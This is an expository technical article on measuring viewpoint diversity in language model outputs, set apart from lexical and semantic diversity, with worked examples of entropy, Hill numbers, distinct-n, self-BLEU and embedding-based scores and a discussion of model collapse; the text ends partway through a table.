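# Measuring viewpoint diversity in language model outputs, as distinct from diversity of wording and meaning

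## What counts as a viewpoint, and how it differs from wording and meaning

A large language model generates text partly at random, so asking it the same question many times produces many different texts. Researchers call the variety among these texts diversity, and most of their measures of it concern vocabulary or subject matter. Viewpoint diversity is the variety of positions the texts take on a question and of the reasons they give. It matters most for moral and political questions, where a reader could see a hundred differently worded answers that all express the same opinion.

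Suppose someone asks a model many times whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings. The model says that it is wrong in 60% of its answers, that it depends on the circumstances in 30%, and that it is permissible in 10%. After further training, the shares are 97%, 3% and 0%. The prose is as varied as before, with one answer discussing a bad haircut, another discussing a failed novel, and a third quoting a grandmother, but almost all the answers now reach the same verdict.

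### Wording, meaning, stance and reasons

Lexical diversity is the variety of words and word sequences in a set of texts. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, measure it as the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams, averaged over runs of one, two and three words. Semantic diversity is variety of meaning. To estimate it, they turn each sentence into an embedding, a vector that a trained model assigns to a text so that related texts tend to lie close together, and take the average cosine distance between all pairs of embeddings in the set. Lexical and semantic diversity can differ because texts can express the same meaning in different words, or different meanings in similar words. A high score on either measure isn't good in itself, since a randomly initialised model can produce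 highly diverse word sequences of no practical value, and irrelevant content can raise semantic diversity.

The haircut answer and the novel answer differ in meaning, but both may hold that the lie is wrong. Viewpoint therefore needs its own definition, which has two parts. A stance is the position a text takes towards a stated proposition, such as for, against or neutral. The reasons are why the text takes that position. In *Comprehensive Viewpoint Representations for a Deeper Understanding of User Interactions*, Draws, Inel and colleagues (2022) built a label with both parts for documents on debated topics. It records stance on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing (−3) to strongly supporting (3). For reasons, they used seven "logics of evaluation" from communication science: inspired, popular, moral, civic, economic, functional and ecological. Each logic is an idea of what makes something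 good. "Women should be treated fairly" and "empowering women would benefit the economy" both support feminism, but the first uses a moral logic and the second an economic one. A label that recorded only for or against would treat them as the same viewpoint.

A viewpoint includes both a stance and the reasons for it, and neither determines the other. Two answers may both condemn a friendly lie, one because it erodes trust and the other because the friend loses a chance to improve. Kindness can be a reason for or against telling the lie. *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results* (Draws, Roy and colleagues, 2023) therefore sets three requirements for a diverse list of documents: the stances average out to neutral, every strength of stance appears in equal proportion (stance diversity), and the reasons within each stance are balanced. A list split evenly between the extreme stances, −3 and 3,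 is neutral on average but lacks stance diversity because it contains no moderate opinions.

How finely stances are divided can affect which differences a system responds to. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026) describes a system that shows users opinions unlike their own. Its experiments kept the selection rule fixed and varied only how stance was represented, which determined the differences the system could act on. One version recorded a viewpoint's position on each of five concepts within a single issue. The 63 participants reconstructed those positions less accurately where the viewpoint was neutral than where they agreed or disagreed with it. The study covered one issue in one language, and poor recall may explain part of the result, but the finding suggests some care with middle categories such as "it depends".

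### Elements and categories

Any measure of diversity requires first deciding what the items are and how to sort them into kinds. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) call these elements and categories in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, following a framework that Stirling proposed for use across disciplines. In ecology the elements are animals and the categories are species, while in the lying example they are answers and positions. Diversity then has three dimensions. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the elements fall into them, and disparity is how much the categories differ from one another.

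Among 188 papers on language processing that quantify diversity, Estève and colleagues found about 80 measures with more than 100 names. A plain count of categories appears in 78 of the papers, an average of pairwise distances in 52, and some ratio of distinct items to all items in 43. Measures of balance alone appear in only 3. Their rarity matters for the lying example, where the loss of diversity is mostly a loss of balance. The number of positions drops only from three to two, while the share of the most common one climbs from 60% to 97%. In many of the papers, the researchers use no categories and compute distances between the texts themselves, so there is no share of a position to follow over time.

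The choice of category can reverse a finding. *emb-diversity* (2026) reports a comparison of human and machine essays on the same topics, using a sample of about 800 essays. The machine essays were about as diverse as the human ones under an embedding model for meaning (mean pairwise distance 0.824 against 0.825), but far less diverse under one for style (0.089 against 0.348). Neither distance measures what the essays argued. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that further training and prompting for diversity could raise the diversity scores of generated educational material while concentrating it further in teaching practices that were already overrepresented.

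*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) builds a formal framework on this dependence. Whoever evaluates the model must first name the differences that matter to them. Each difference becomes a "structure", a function that scores any text from 0 to 1 for how fully it exhibits the feature. A structure's default is its average score over everything the model might write after a given prompt. For the lying question, one could define three structures, one for each verdict, and their defaults before training would be 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Another evaluator might score whether the answer mentions trust, or God, and would get different defaults from the same texts. The framework leaves the question of which structures are right to the people affected.

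Less variety is sometimes desirable. Rios-Sialer gives toxicity as an example of a trait to eliminate. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variation depends on the task, and that a question about the capital of France should get the same answer every time. The case for viewpoint diversity applies only to questions on which reasonable people differ.

### Many samples, many prompts, one answer

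Variety can be measured in three ways. Researchers can give a model the same prompt many times and compare the answers, which Guo and colleagues call per-input diversity. They can also give it many different prompts and compare one answer to each (across-input diversity, which Guo and colleagues' benchmark measures), or count the positions presented within one long answer. A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Dhingra observes that current models tend to give consolidated answers that mention several perspectives, and that their responses vary less from one to the next as a result. If every answer to the lying question surveyed all three positions and ended with "it depends", each reader would see all three, but counting verdicts across samples would yield only one.

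These distinctions correspond fairly well to three ideals that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) set out in *Position* for models that serve people with differing values.

Overton pluralism is a property of a single response. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public regards as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define the window W(x) for a question x as the set of all reasonable answers, where an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it presents every answer in W(x). Someone must decide which answers belong in the window, and choosing badly leads to false balance, where a fringe claim is presented as equal to a well-supported one.

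Distributional pluralism concerns many samples for one prompt. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population G if it gives each answer in the same proportion as people in G do. The shares in G are the reference distribution, and distributional pluralism is undefined without one. If 60% of some population think the lie is wrong, 30% think it depends and 10% think it permissible, then the invented model was distributionally pluralistic before its training. It became so through training if the population instead splits 97 to 3. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful opinion that is common in the population will also be common in the output of a distributionally pluralistic model.

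Steerable pluralism concerns how a model's answers vary when prompts name different perspectives, such as those of a school of philosophy or a religious community. Each answer should faithfully reflect the perspective named. A model can stop giving the "permissible" verdict unprompted and still argue for it competently when a user asks for a consequentialist's view. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether users think to ask. Steering toward a broadly defined perspective can also reduce a varied group to a stereotype.

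### Training on generated text

The fall from 60/30/10 to 97/3/0 is invented, but a known process, model collapse, could cause a similar one through self-training. Self-training means training a model on text that it, or an earlier version of it, produced. Model collapse is the progressive loss of the original data's variety, rare content first, when developers train models on generated data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) attributes it to biases in how a model learns and resamples, and to learning from finite data, which together keep a model from perfectly regenerating what it learned from. Because the data is finite, a batch of 20 answers in the example would miss a position with a 10% share about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power 20), and one with a 3% share about 54% of the time. If the next model reproduces the shares in its training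 batch, a position that drops out once does not return.

The same work extends the idea to groups of models, which can degenerate together when they learn from their collective output. Experiments by Guo and other colleagues found that lexical and semantic diversity declined over repeated rounds, but such declines do not show whether the diversity of positions changed. Successive commercial models do not necessarily follow the same path. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, sampled 27 systems on 155 topics and found that newer releases generally made more diverse factual claims, although every system was less diverse than a baseline of ordinary web search results.

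### Entropy and the effective number of positions

To track such a loss one needs a number that responds to the shares. The usual starting point is Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain one is about the category of a randomly drawn item. If the positions have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where ln is the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, and a position with share zero contributes nothing. Before training,

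H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Entropy is zero when all answers agree. With K positions, its maximum is ln K, which occurs when the answers are split equally among them. After training, the entropy is 0.13 nats, the sum of two terms that round to 0.03 and 0.11.

Entropy in nats is hard to interpret, and ratios of entropies mislead. Going from two equally common positions to four doubles the entropy, while going from eight to sixteen raises it by only a third. The effective number of positions, exp(H), avoids this problem. It is the number of equally common positions that would give the same entropy. In the example it falls from 2.45 before training to 1.14 afterwards (exponentiating the rounded 0.90 would give 2.46). Unanimous answers score exactly 1, so the answers after training are nearly unanimous. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition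 into variety, balance and disparity*, describes the replication principle, under which pooling two collections that have equal distributions and no types in common doubles the effective number. This property justifies calling one collection "twice as diverse" as another, and Wright and colleagues chose exp(H) for their study of claims partly because of it.

It belongs to a family called the Hill numbers, after the ecologist who introduced them. The Hill number of order q is

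D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q)),

with exp(H) filling the gap at q = 1, where the formula is undefined. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) uses the family for species, and the formula carries over to positions unchanged. The order sets how much rare positions count.

| Order q | What it amounts to | Before (60/30/10) | After (97/3/0) |
|---|---|---|---|
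| 0 | Number of positions present at all | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | exp(H), each position weighted by its share | 2.45 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1 divided by the sum of squared shares | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| ∞ | 1 divided by the largest share | 1.67 | 1.03 |

Order 0 weights rare and common positions equally, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) points out, while order infinity ignores rare positions altogether. If the last 3% of answers had split into 2% "depends" and 1% "permissible", order 0 would have stayed at 3, showing no loss, while order 1 would have fallen to 1.17. But order 0 also shows most clearly when a minority position disappears, so reporting several orders is safer than choosing one.

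The effective number depends on how the categories are chosen. Merging "depends" and "permissible" into "not always wrong" lowers the figure before training from 2.45 to 1.96, even though the answers are the same. The effective number also treats all categories as equally far apart. An even split between "wrong" and "depends" scores 2, and so does an even split between "wrong" and "permissible", though most people would call the second a deeper disagreement. *More Is Not More* (2026), which studies opinions in simulations with language models, therefore reports both the number of opinion types and the mean pairwise distance between opinions.

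Overlapping categories can also inflate a count of viewpoints, though less obviously. Rios-Sialer asked a model for short love stories about a nurse and scored them on four structures: male nurse, female nurse, different-sex couple and same-sex couple. The average scores were 0.017, 0.726, 0.990 and 0.000. Rescaled to sum to one, they give an effective number of about 2.07. But a model that always wrote about a female nurse in a different-sex couple would score exactly 2, because each story belongs to two categories. Rios-Sialer interprets the figure as the number of operating structures, which differs from the number of positions. Counting positions requires putting each answer in only one category.

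Pooling answers from several prompts can also mislead. Van Dam shows how to factor the effective number of a pooled collection into an average within its parts and a number between them. Suppose a model always answers "wrong" to one wording of the lying question and "permissible" to another, and both wordings are asked equally often. The pooled answers have an effective number of 2, the product of 1 within each wording and 2 between them. The model gives two positions on the question, but a user who keeps to one wording will see only one of them.

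Finally, the diversity figure depends on how many answers one samples. Wright and colleagues note that taking equal numbers from two models favours the less diverse one, because its few categories appear quickly while the other's rare ones are still unseen. They use the number of categories that appear only once or twice to estimate how completely each sample represents its source, then reduce every sample to the completeness of the least complete one. This correction is small for three verdicts, but there may be dozens of reasons, and for those it could easily determine which of two models looks more diverse.

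## Word-overlap and repetition measures

The diversity measures that are easiest to compute measure only how much wording repeats, without sorting answers into positions. Researchers who study model collapse rely on them heavily. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists fewer distinct n-grams and lower entropy among the signs of collapse. Whether such measures also detect the loss of a viewpoint depends on how closely viewpoint and wording are correlated.

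### Distinct-n

Distinct-n, the lexical diversity measure described earlier, is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. Researchers introduced it in 2016 to penalise chatbots that answered everything with "I don't know". Here are two invented sets of answers to the lying question.

| Set A: two against two | Set B: unanimous |
|---|---|
| A kind lie to a friend is wrong. | Yes, honesty matters more than sparing someone's feelings. |
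| A kind lie to a friend is fine. | Friends deserve the truth, even when it hurts. |
| A kind lie to your friend is wrong. | Deceiving people you love is wrong, however kind. |
| A kind lie to your friend is fine. | That would betray her trust, so don't lie. |

Every answer has eight words and so seven bigrams (runs of two words), which makes 28 per set. In set A only ten are different: seven from the first answer, "is fine" from the second, and "to your" and "your friend" from the third. Its distinct-2 is therefore 10/28, or 0.36. No bigram occurs twice in set B, so its distinct-2 is 28/28, or 1.00. Distinct-2 ranks the sets in the wrong order for viewpoint diversity, because the effective number of positions is 2 in set A and 1 in set B.

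If a model gave set A before further training and set B after it, it would have lost one of its two positions while distinct-2 nearly tripled, so anyone relying on distinct-2 would miss the loss. If the model went from B to A, distinct-2 would drop by almost two thirds even though the model had gained a position, which would be a false alarm. Missing a loss is probably more harmful, since a false alarm at least prompts someone to read the answers.

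Both errors arise because a stance can depend on a single word. Replacing one word changes at most two bigrams. That is two of the seven bigrams in these short answers, but two of 199 in a 200-word answer, which is closer to the length models usually write.

Distinct-n also depends on how much text one collects. If the model behind set B gave each of its four answers a second time, the score would fall from 1.00 to 0.50 (28 different bigrams out of 56) with no change in the model. Each extra word adds to the total, but only a new word or phrase adds to the count of different ones. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, drew texts of various lengths from one fixed distribution of words and found that the score fell sharply as the texts grew. They proposed dividing by the number of different words one would expect at that length:

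EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

In EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct), N is the number of different words, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different words if each word were drawn at random, with all V equally likely. With a vocabulary of 30,522, it is about 8,500 for a text of 10,000 words and about 29,400 for one of 100,000. The uncorrected ratio, N/C, would therefore fall from 0.85 to 0.29 even if the words in both texts were picked entirely at random.

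Across ten dialogue systems, the correction raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. On Twitter data, however, the corrected score still fell as texts got longer. Other researchers first cut all texts to the same length or, as in *Diverse, not Short* (2025), rank each text only against others of the same length. None of these methods helps with the comparison of sets A and B, because all the answers in them are equally long.

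### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a score for machine translation that measures how many of a translation's n-grams also occur in reference translations. Self-BLEU applies it within a set of generated texts. One text plays the part of the translation, and the others serve as its references. For each n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the text's n-grams that occur in at least one other text, counting a repeated n-gram no more often than it occurs in any single reference. Then

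BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where b is a penalty for texts shorter than their references and equals 1 when the lengths match. Self-BLEU is the average of this score over all the texts. A high value means that the texts are alike, so many researchers report 1 − self-BLEU.

In the first answer of set A, all eight words, all seven two-word runs, all six three-word runs and four of the five four-word runs also occur in other answers. The exception is "a friend is wrong". The answer's score is (1 × 1 × 1 × 0.8)^(1/4), or 0.95, and the other three answers get the same score. The answers in set B have no words in common, so their self-BLEU is 0. Subtracting self-BLEU from 1 gives a diversity of 0.05 for set A, which is divided, and 1 for set B, which is unanimous. As before, the unanimous set is wrongly ranked as more diverse.

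Self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of texts, because each new text adds possible matches. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) avoids it because of a related bias from sample length, and uses the entropy of word frequencies instead. Liu and colleagues point out that the computation Self-BLEU requires also grows with the square of the number of texts.

### Entropy rate

The entropy formula for positions also works for words, with the share of each word in place of the share of each position. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports word entropy alongside distinct-n for the answers in its study of how models express values. Word entropy ignores order, so a text has the same word entropy after its words are shuffled. The entropy rate accounts for order by measuring the average uncertainty about the next word given everything before it.

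One can estimate it without a language model, by looking for repeated phrases. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, uses an estimator that the mathematician Ioannis Kontoyiannis and colleagues published in 1998:

Ĥ = n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ).

Here n is the number of words, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest run of words starting at position i that has not occurred earlier in the text. Take the nine words "it is wrong because it is wrong to lie". The first four words are new, so each has Λ = 1. At the second "it", the run "it is wrong" has occurred before but "it is wrong to" has not, so Λ = 4. The remaining values are 3, 2, 1 and 1, and all nine sum to 15. The estimate is 9 × log₂ 9 / 15, or 1.90 bits per word, compared with 3.17 if all nine words were different.

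The estimate is too high for short texts because early words have little preceding text to match. Mitchell therefore uses the first 1,500 words of each document and discards anything shorter, which rules out sets A and B. A more basic problem for measuring viewpoint diversity is that the estimator scores each document separately, so a hundred copies of the same well-written essay would each get a high score.

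### A test that separates content from form

Sets A and B were designed to be difficult for the measures. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) provides evidence from sets of five responses written by crowdworkers. For a high-content set, a worker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure. The same worker then made a low-content set by picking one of those responses and rephrasing it five times, keeping the content and changing the form. One low-content set answers the question "what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" with "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three more ways of saying that nothing happened.

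The test used 200 sets for each of three tasks: ending a story, replying to an online comment, and completing a three-word prompt. A good measure should give high-content sets higher scores. The table below shows the rank correlation between each measure and the type of set. The figure in brackets is the best accuracy any single cut-off score achieved in telling the two types apart, where guessing would give 50%.

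| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 (77%) | 0.34 (67%) | 0.33 (68%) |
| N-gram cosine similarity | 0.56 (77%) | 0.33 (66%) | 0.36 (67%) |
| BERTScore (neural) | 0.59 (77%) | 0.49 (74%) | 0.40 (69%) |
| BERT-STS (neural) | 0.60 (78%) | 0.46 (72%) | 0.65 (82%) |
| Sentence-BERT (neural) | 0.77 (90%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.68 (81%) |
| Human raters | 0.85 (95%) | 0.63 (81%) | 0.78 (89%) |

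The neural measures use trained models to score how similar two sentences are, and Sentence-BERT compares their embeddings. It came closest to the human raters and nearly matched them on replies. The n-gram measures did worst but still beat guessing. Tevet and Berant observe that it is almost impossible to vary content without varying form, so some correlation is to be expected. They also released a harder collection of 3,000 sets, chosen so that distinct-n had no correlation with content. On replies from that collection, human raters scored 0.7 and Sentence-BERT 0.6. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also found little agreement between measures of form and measures of content, and judged the content measures more reliable.

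In this test, content means anything a response might say, so five responses can differ in content while taking the same side. The test therefore gives only indirect evidence about viewpoints. Still, a measure that is poor at detecting when five sentences say the same thing is unlikely to detect when they take the same side.

In a second test, Tevet and Berant varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. Distinct-n correlated with temperature more strongly than human ratings did, at 0.76 to 0.91 across the three tasks, against 0.69 to 0.81 for the human raters. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form. Raising the temperature to get more varied opinions may well increase distinct-n without making the opinions more varied.

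### Under repeated training

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) ran the standard early experiment on diversity under self-training in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on human texts, had it generate a synthetic dataset of the same size, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on that dataset. They repeated the generation and training steps until they had six models, and ran the procedure for news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. To remove the effect of length, they computed distinct-n on texts of fixed size. Each cell below gives the scores of the human texts, the first model and the sixth, in percent. The last column gives the mean pairwise distance between sentence embeddings.

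| Task | Distinct-3 | 1 − self-BLEU | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 73.3 → 74.6 → 65.3 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 71.0 → 64.2 → 57.5 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 67.0 → 61.6 → 60.3 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Distinct-3 fell substantially in every task, self-BLEU showed a smaller loss of diversity, and the embedding distance hardly changed. Some of the repetition was obvious in the abstracts, which often end with a link to code in the training data. Later models added one link after another. Guo and colleagues report that stories lost the most diversity. That is true by the ratio of unique words to total words, but abstracts lost more by distinct-3. Discarding the 20% of synthetic texts that a grammar classifier rated lowest made the decline steeper, presumably because such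 a filter tends to keep conventional sentences. Mixing in fresh human texts each round helped only slightly.

Newer work shows that the result depends on how the model samples its words. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained GPT-2 on its own continuations of Wikipedia articles for nine rounds. With sampling at a temperature of 0.9, a diversity score based on repeated n-grams fell from 88 to 25, and self-BLEU rose from 33 to 55. With sampling straight from the model's probabilities, the text became less repetitive by both measures, as the diversity score rose from 95 to almost 100 and self-BLEU fell from 24 to 7. But the text also became much worse, and its score for likeness to human text dropped from 90 to 7 out of 100.

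Software can also cause a sharp fall in measured diversity. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on its own text for three rounds, and the share of four-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.98 to 0.15. The cause was the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. Their software used the same random draws for every prompt in a batch and repeated those draws each round, so the same phrases kept being chosen. When each prompt had its own seed, the share stayed above 0.99. Even with separate seeds, three of the study's eight models became incoherent, which the four-word measure did not detect. The finding doesn't invalidate earlier experiments that sampled differently, but it is a reason to check the seeds before attributing a sharp fall in diversity to self-training.

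Surface features don't all move in the same direction. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026), five small models went through eleven generations each, counting the original model as the first. In GPT-2's output, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" rose by 126% and hedges such as "perhaps" by 44%, while question marks fell by 92% and passive constructions by 56%. The ratio of different words to all words rose from 89% to 98%, whereas Guo and colleagues found that it fell. The scale of measurement may account for some of the disagreement, because a model's output can have little repetition within a paragraph and still use the same few words in every document. Liu computed the ratio within windows of 100 words, while the ratios in the earlier study, all under 8%, must come from much longer stretches of text.

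Liu proposes that constructions requiring more nested grammar disappear faster. Pooled over the five models, the rate of decline correlated at 0.54 with grammatical depth and at 0.23 with how common a feature was at the start. The models differed on particular features, and in one of them question marks rose by 44%. The counts are hard to interpret as a measure of viewpoints, because more hedges could mean that more answers amount to "it depends" or that the same verdicts now come with a "perhaps".

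Mitchell's study shows that the entropy rate works better when a model repeats phrases than when it rephrases text. Mitchell fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for six rounds on its own long documents and compared the estimator with the model's own uncertainty about each next word. Within a topic, the two measures ranked the documents from successive rounds in a broadly similar order (an average rank correlation of 0.45, positive for 30 of 39 topics). Fine-tuning had made the model repeat phrases, which is what the estimator detects. One late document alternated between the same two paragraphs about eight times. When a model instead rephrased existing documents repeatedly, the averages of the two measures still declined together, but their rankings of documents within a round were unrelated, so the estimator did not identify which documents had lost most. A gradual loss of viewpoints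 in fluent, unrepetitive prose seems closer to this second case.

Mitchell also used the estimator as a filter, training each round on the half of the documents with the highest entropy rate. After six rounds, each document was more varied, with 42% more distinct three-word runs than without the filter. But self-BLEU between documents was slightly higher, at 0.086 against 0.075, which means the documents were a little more alike. The range of opinions a model gives depends on variety across documents rather than within each one.

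These measures work very well for detecting repetition. The entropy rate of a 1,500-word document takes under 10 milliseconds to compute and needs no model, and distinct-n is a simple count. They can find looping paragraphs, stock openings and duplicated answers in a large training set before anyone spends money on a closer look. Exact duplicates also take identical positions, but near-duplicates can take different ones. Set A, for example, has a self-BLEU of 0.95 and an even split of opinion.

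## Embedding spread and why opposite opinions can lie close together

Tevet and Berant's test showed that embedding measures detect paraphrases far better than word counts do. But they can miss a change of side, because embedding models mostly learn from tasks where sides don't matter. In search, for example, articles for and against a policy are both good results for a query about it, so training tends to pull their embeddings together.

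### Three scores for a set of embeddings

Researchers usually rescale each embedding to length 1. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is then their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. For N texts with embeddings x₁ to x_N, the mean pairwise distance is

MPD = (sum of 1 − xᵢ·xⱼ over all pairs) / (N(N − 1)/2).

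Collecting more texts makes this figure more precise but doesn't tend to raise it, which is one reason *More Is Not More* uses it as the main measure of opinion diversity.

An average distance doesn't show how many groups the texts form, so Qiyang Yao, who wrote the study, also counts clusters. Each text starts as its own cluster, and an algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are most similar on average, until no two clusters have an average similarity above a cut-off, which Yao set at 0.65. The choice of cut-off can reverse a comparison. For one model, at a cut-off of 0.55, opinions from plain answers formed 61 clusters per question, while opinions from answers written in a role, such as a schoolteacher, formed 72. At 0.75, the plain answers had 183 clusters and the role-played ones 134. The plain answers contained about twice as many opinions, and at a high cut-off nearly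 every opinion becomes its own cluster.

The Vendi score needs no cut-off. One fills an N × N table with the similarity of every pair of texts, divides each entry by N, and computes the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N, which sum to 1. The score is

VS = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …)).

This is the formula for the effective number of positions, with eigenvalues in place of shares. If all the texts in a group had the same embedding, and the embeddings of different groups were at right angles, the eigenvalues would equal the groups' shares. The 60/30/10 split on the lying question would then score 2.45. Like the cluster count, the Vendi score tends to rise with the number of texts, so Yao compared random subsets of equal size and averaged over 30 draws.

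The embeddings of opposing answers can be far from perpendicular. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) compares a person's statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics with two other texts. One repeats the statement almost word for word but changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The other keeps the opinion but changes the words, arguing that true freedom requires secular legislation. Under sentence-T5-XL, a standard embedding model, the original's similarity was 0.87 to the text that contradicts it and 0.82 to the one that agrees. For a set of two texts with similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2, so all three scores can be calculated from these similarities.

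| Score | Original and its contradiction | Original and its paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Clusters at a cut-off of 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 1.27 | 1.35 |

The cluster count is the same for both sets, and the other two scores rank the pair that agrees as more diverse than the pair that disagrees.

### What a lost stance does to the average distance

One bad example might be a curiosity. A short derivation shows when the problem is general.

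Suppose that a share p of a model's answers takes one stance and the remaining 1 − p takes the other. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average embeddings of the two groups, and d the straight-line distance between them. The expected similarity of two randomly drawn answers is the dot product of the overall average with itself, so their expected distance is

1 − |pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₂|².

In the same way, two answers that share the first stance have an expected distance of W₁ = 1 − |μ₁|², and two that share the second have W₂ = 1 − |μ₂|². The squared length of the overall average expands to

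p|μ₁|² + (1 − p)|μ₂|² − p(1 − p)|μ₁ − μ₂|².

Substituting this gives

expected distance = W + p(1 − p)d²,

where W = pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂ is the average spread within a stance. This is the standard division of variance into a part within groups and a part between them. If both stances are equally varied internally, only the second part depends on how the answers divide. Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, the existence of two stances adds at most d²/4.

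If we assume W = 0.30 and d² = 0.10, the expected distance is 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.325 with an even split and 0.300 with unanimity. The measure therefore drops by about 8% when the model loses one of its two positions entirely. If the remaining answers also became a little more varied in other respects, such as the range of anecdotes they use, W could rise to 0.325 and the measure would not change.

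With more than two positions, the term p(1 − p) becomes the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all pairs of positions. In the lying example, this sum falls from 0.27 to 0.03. With the same assumed W and d², the distance therefore falls from 0.327 to 0.303, while the effective number of positions falls by more than half. Losing the last 3% of dissenting answers would lower the distance by another 0.003. The sum is a sound measure of balance, equal to half of 1 − 1/D₂, where D₂ is the Hill number of order 2. But mean pairwise distance multiplies the sum by d² and adds the result to W, which may be much larger and can change for unrelated reasons.

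When Yao gave models an occupation by adding one sentence to the prompt, mean pairwise distance rose by 0.028 to 0.084, depending on the model. Under the assumed values, a rise of that size would be enough to hide the complete loss of one side of an evenly divided question.

The other two scores do only slightly better on the same numbers. Two answers with the same stance have an average similarity of 0.70, and two with opposite stances 0.65. If every pair had exactly its average similarity, a cut-off between 0.65 and 0.70 would produce two clusters, a lower one would produce one, and a higher one would put every answer in its own cluster. Choosing the cut-off that separates the stances would therefore require already knowing where they lie. If the variation within a stance is spread evenly over 30 independent directions, the Vendi score falls from 5.7 to 5.1 when the model becomes unanimous.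 If the unanimous answers varied in 50 directions instead, with the same total spread, the score would be 6.0, higher than when the model gave both stances.

This result depends on d². If d² were 1 instead of 0.10, the expected distance would fall from 0.55 to 0.30, which would be easy to notice. The size of the drop depends on how far apart an embedding model places opposite stances, compared with how widely it scatters texts that share a stance. The nearly constant embedding distance that Guo and colleagues found over six rounds of self-training is therefore hard to interpret. The model may have kept all its positions, or it may have lost some while its subject matter stayed varied.

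### Testing distances against people's votes

Blair and colleagues studied this question in the context of collective decision-making. On the online platforms Polis and Remesh, participants write opinions in their own words and vote on the opinions of others. Organisers would like to embed these texts, group people who think alike, and predict how they would vote on statements they haven't seen. For this to work, people should agree more with texts that lie closer to their own in the embedding space. Blair and colleagues call this preferential similarity, as opposed to the semantic similarity that embedding models learn.

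Their test takes three texts at a time. The anchor, a, is something a participant wrote. The other two are statements that the participant rated, one more favourably (p) and one less favourably (n). An embedding model gets the triplet right if p is more similar to a than n is, so guessing would be right half the time. They split each embedding ψ into two perpendicular parts, ψ_S for stance and values, and ψ_⊥ for everything else, such as style and wording. The difference between the two similarities, or cosine margin, then splits as well:

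ψ(a)·ψ(p) − ψ(a)·ψ(n) = Δ_S + Δ_T,

with Δ_S = ψ_S(a)·(ψ_S(p) − ψ_S(n)) for the preference part, and Δ_T, the same expression in ψ_⊥, for what they call nuisance. Cosine similarity gives the two parts equal weight. When people who share an opinion also share a vocabulary, Δ_T has the right sign and helps. In the legal/illegal example it has the wrong sign, and it is the larger of the two.

The natural data came from 11 datasets with 1,462 participants and about 1.46 million triplets. Three were surveys, two about abortion and one about personalised chatbots, in which people rated statements written by an AI. Three came from Remesh and covered campus protests, foreign intervention and the right to assemble. The other five came from Polis and included discussions of Brexit and Seattle's minimum wage. Four of the Polis datasets had fewer than 20 participants, and one conversation supplied over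 90% of the triplets, so Blair and colleagues averaged accuracy over datasets.

They also made 875 hard triplets by having GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts in two ways. One version reversed the stance and kept most of the wording, while the other kept the stance and changed the wording. The table gives accuracy in percent for four widely used embedding models, before and after retraining that Blair and colleagues designed to correct the problem.

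| Embedding model | Natural, before | Natural, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
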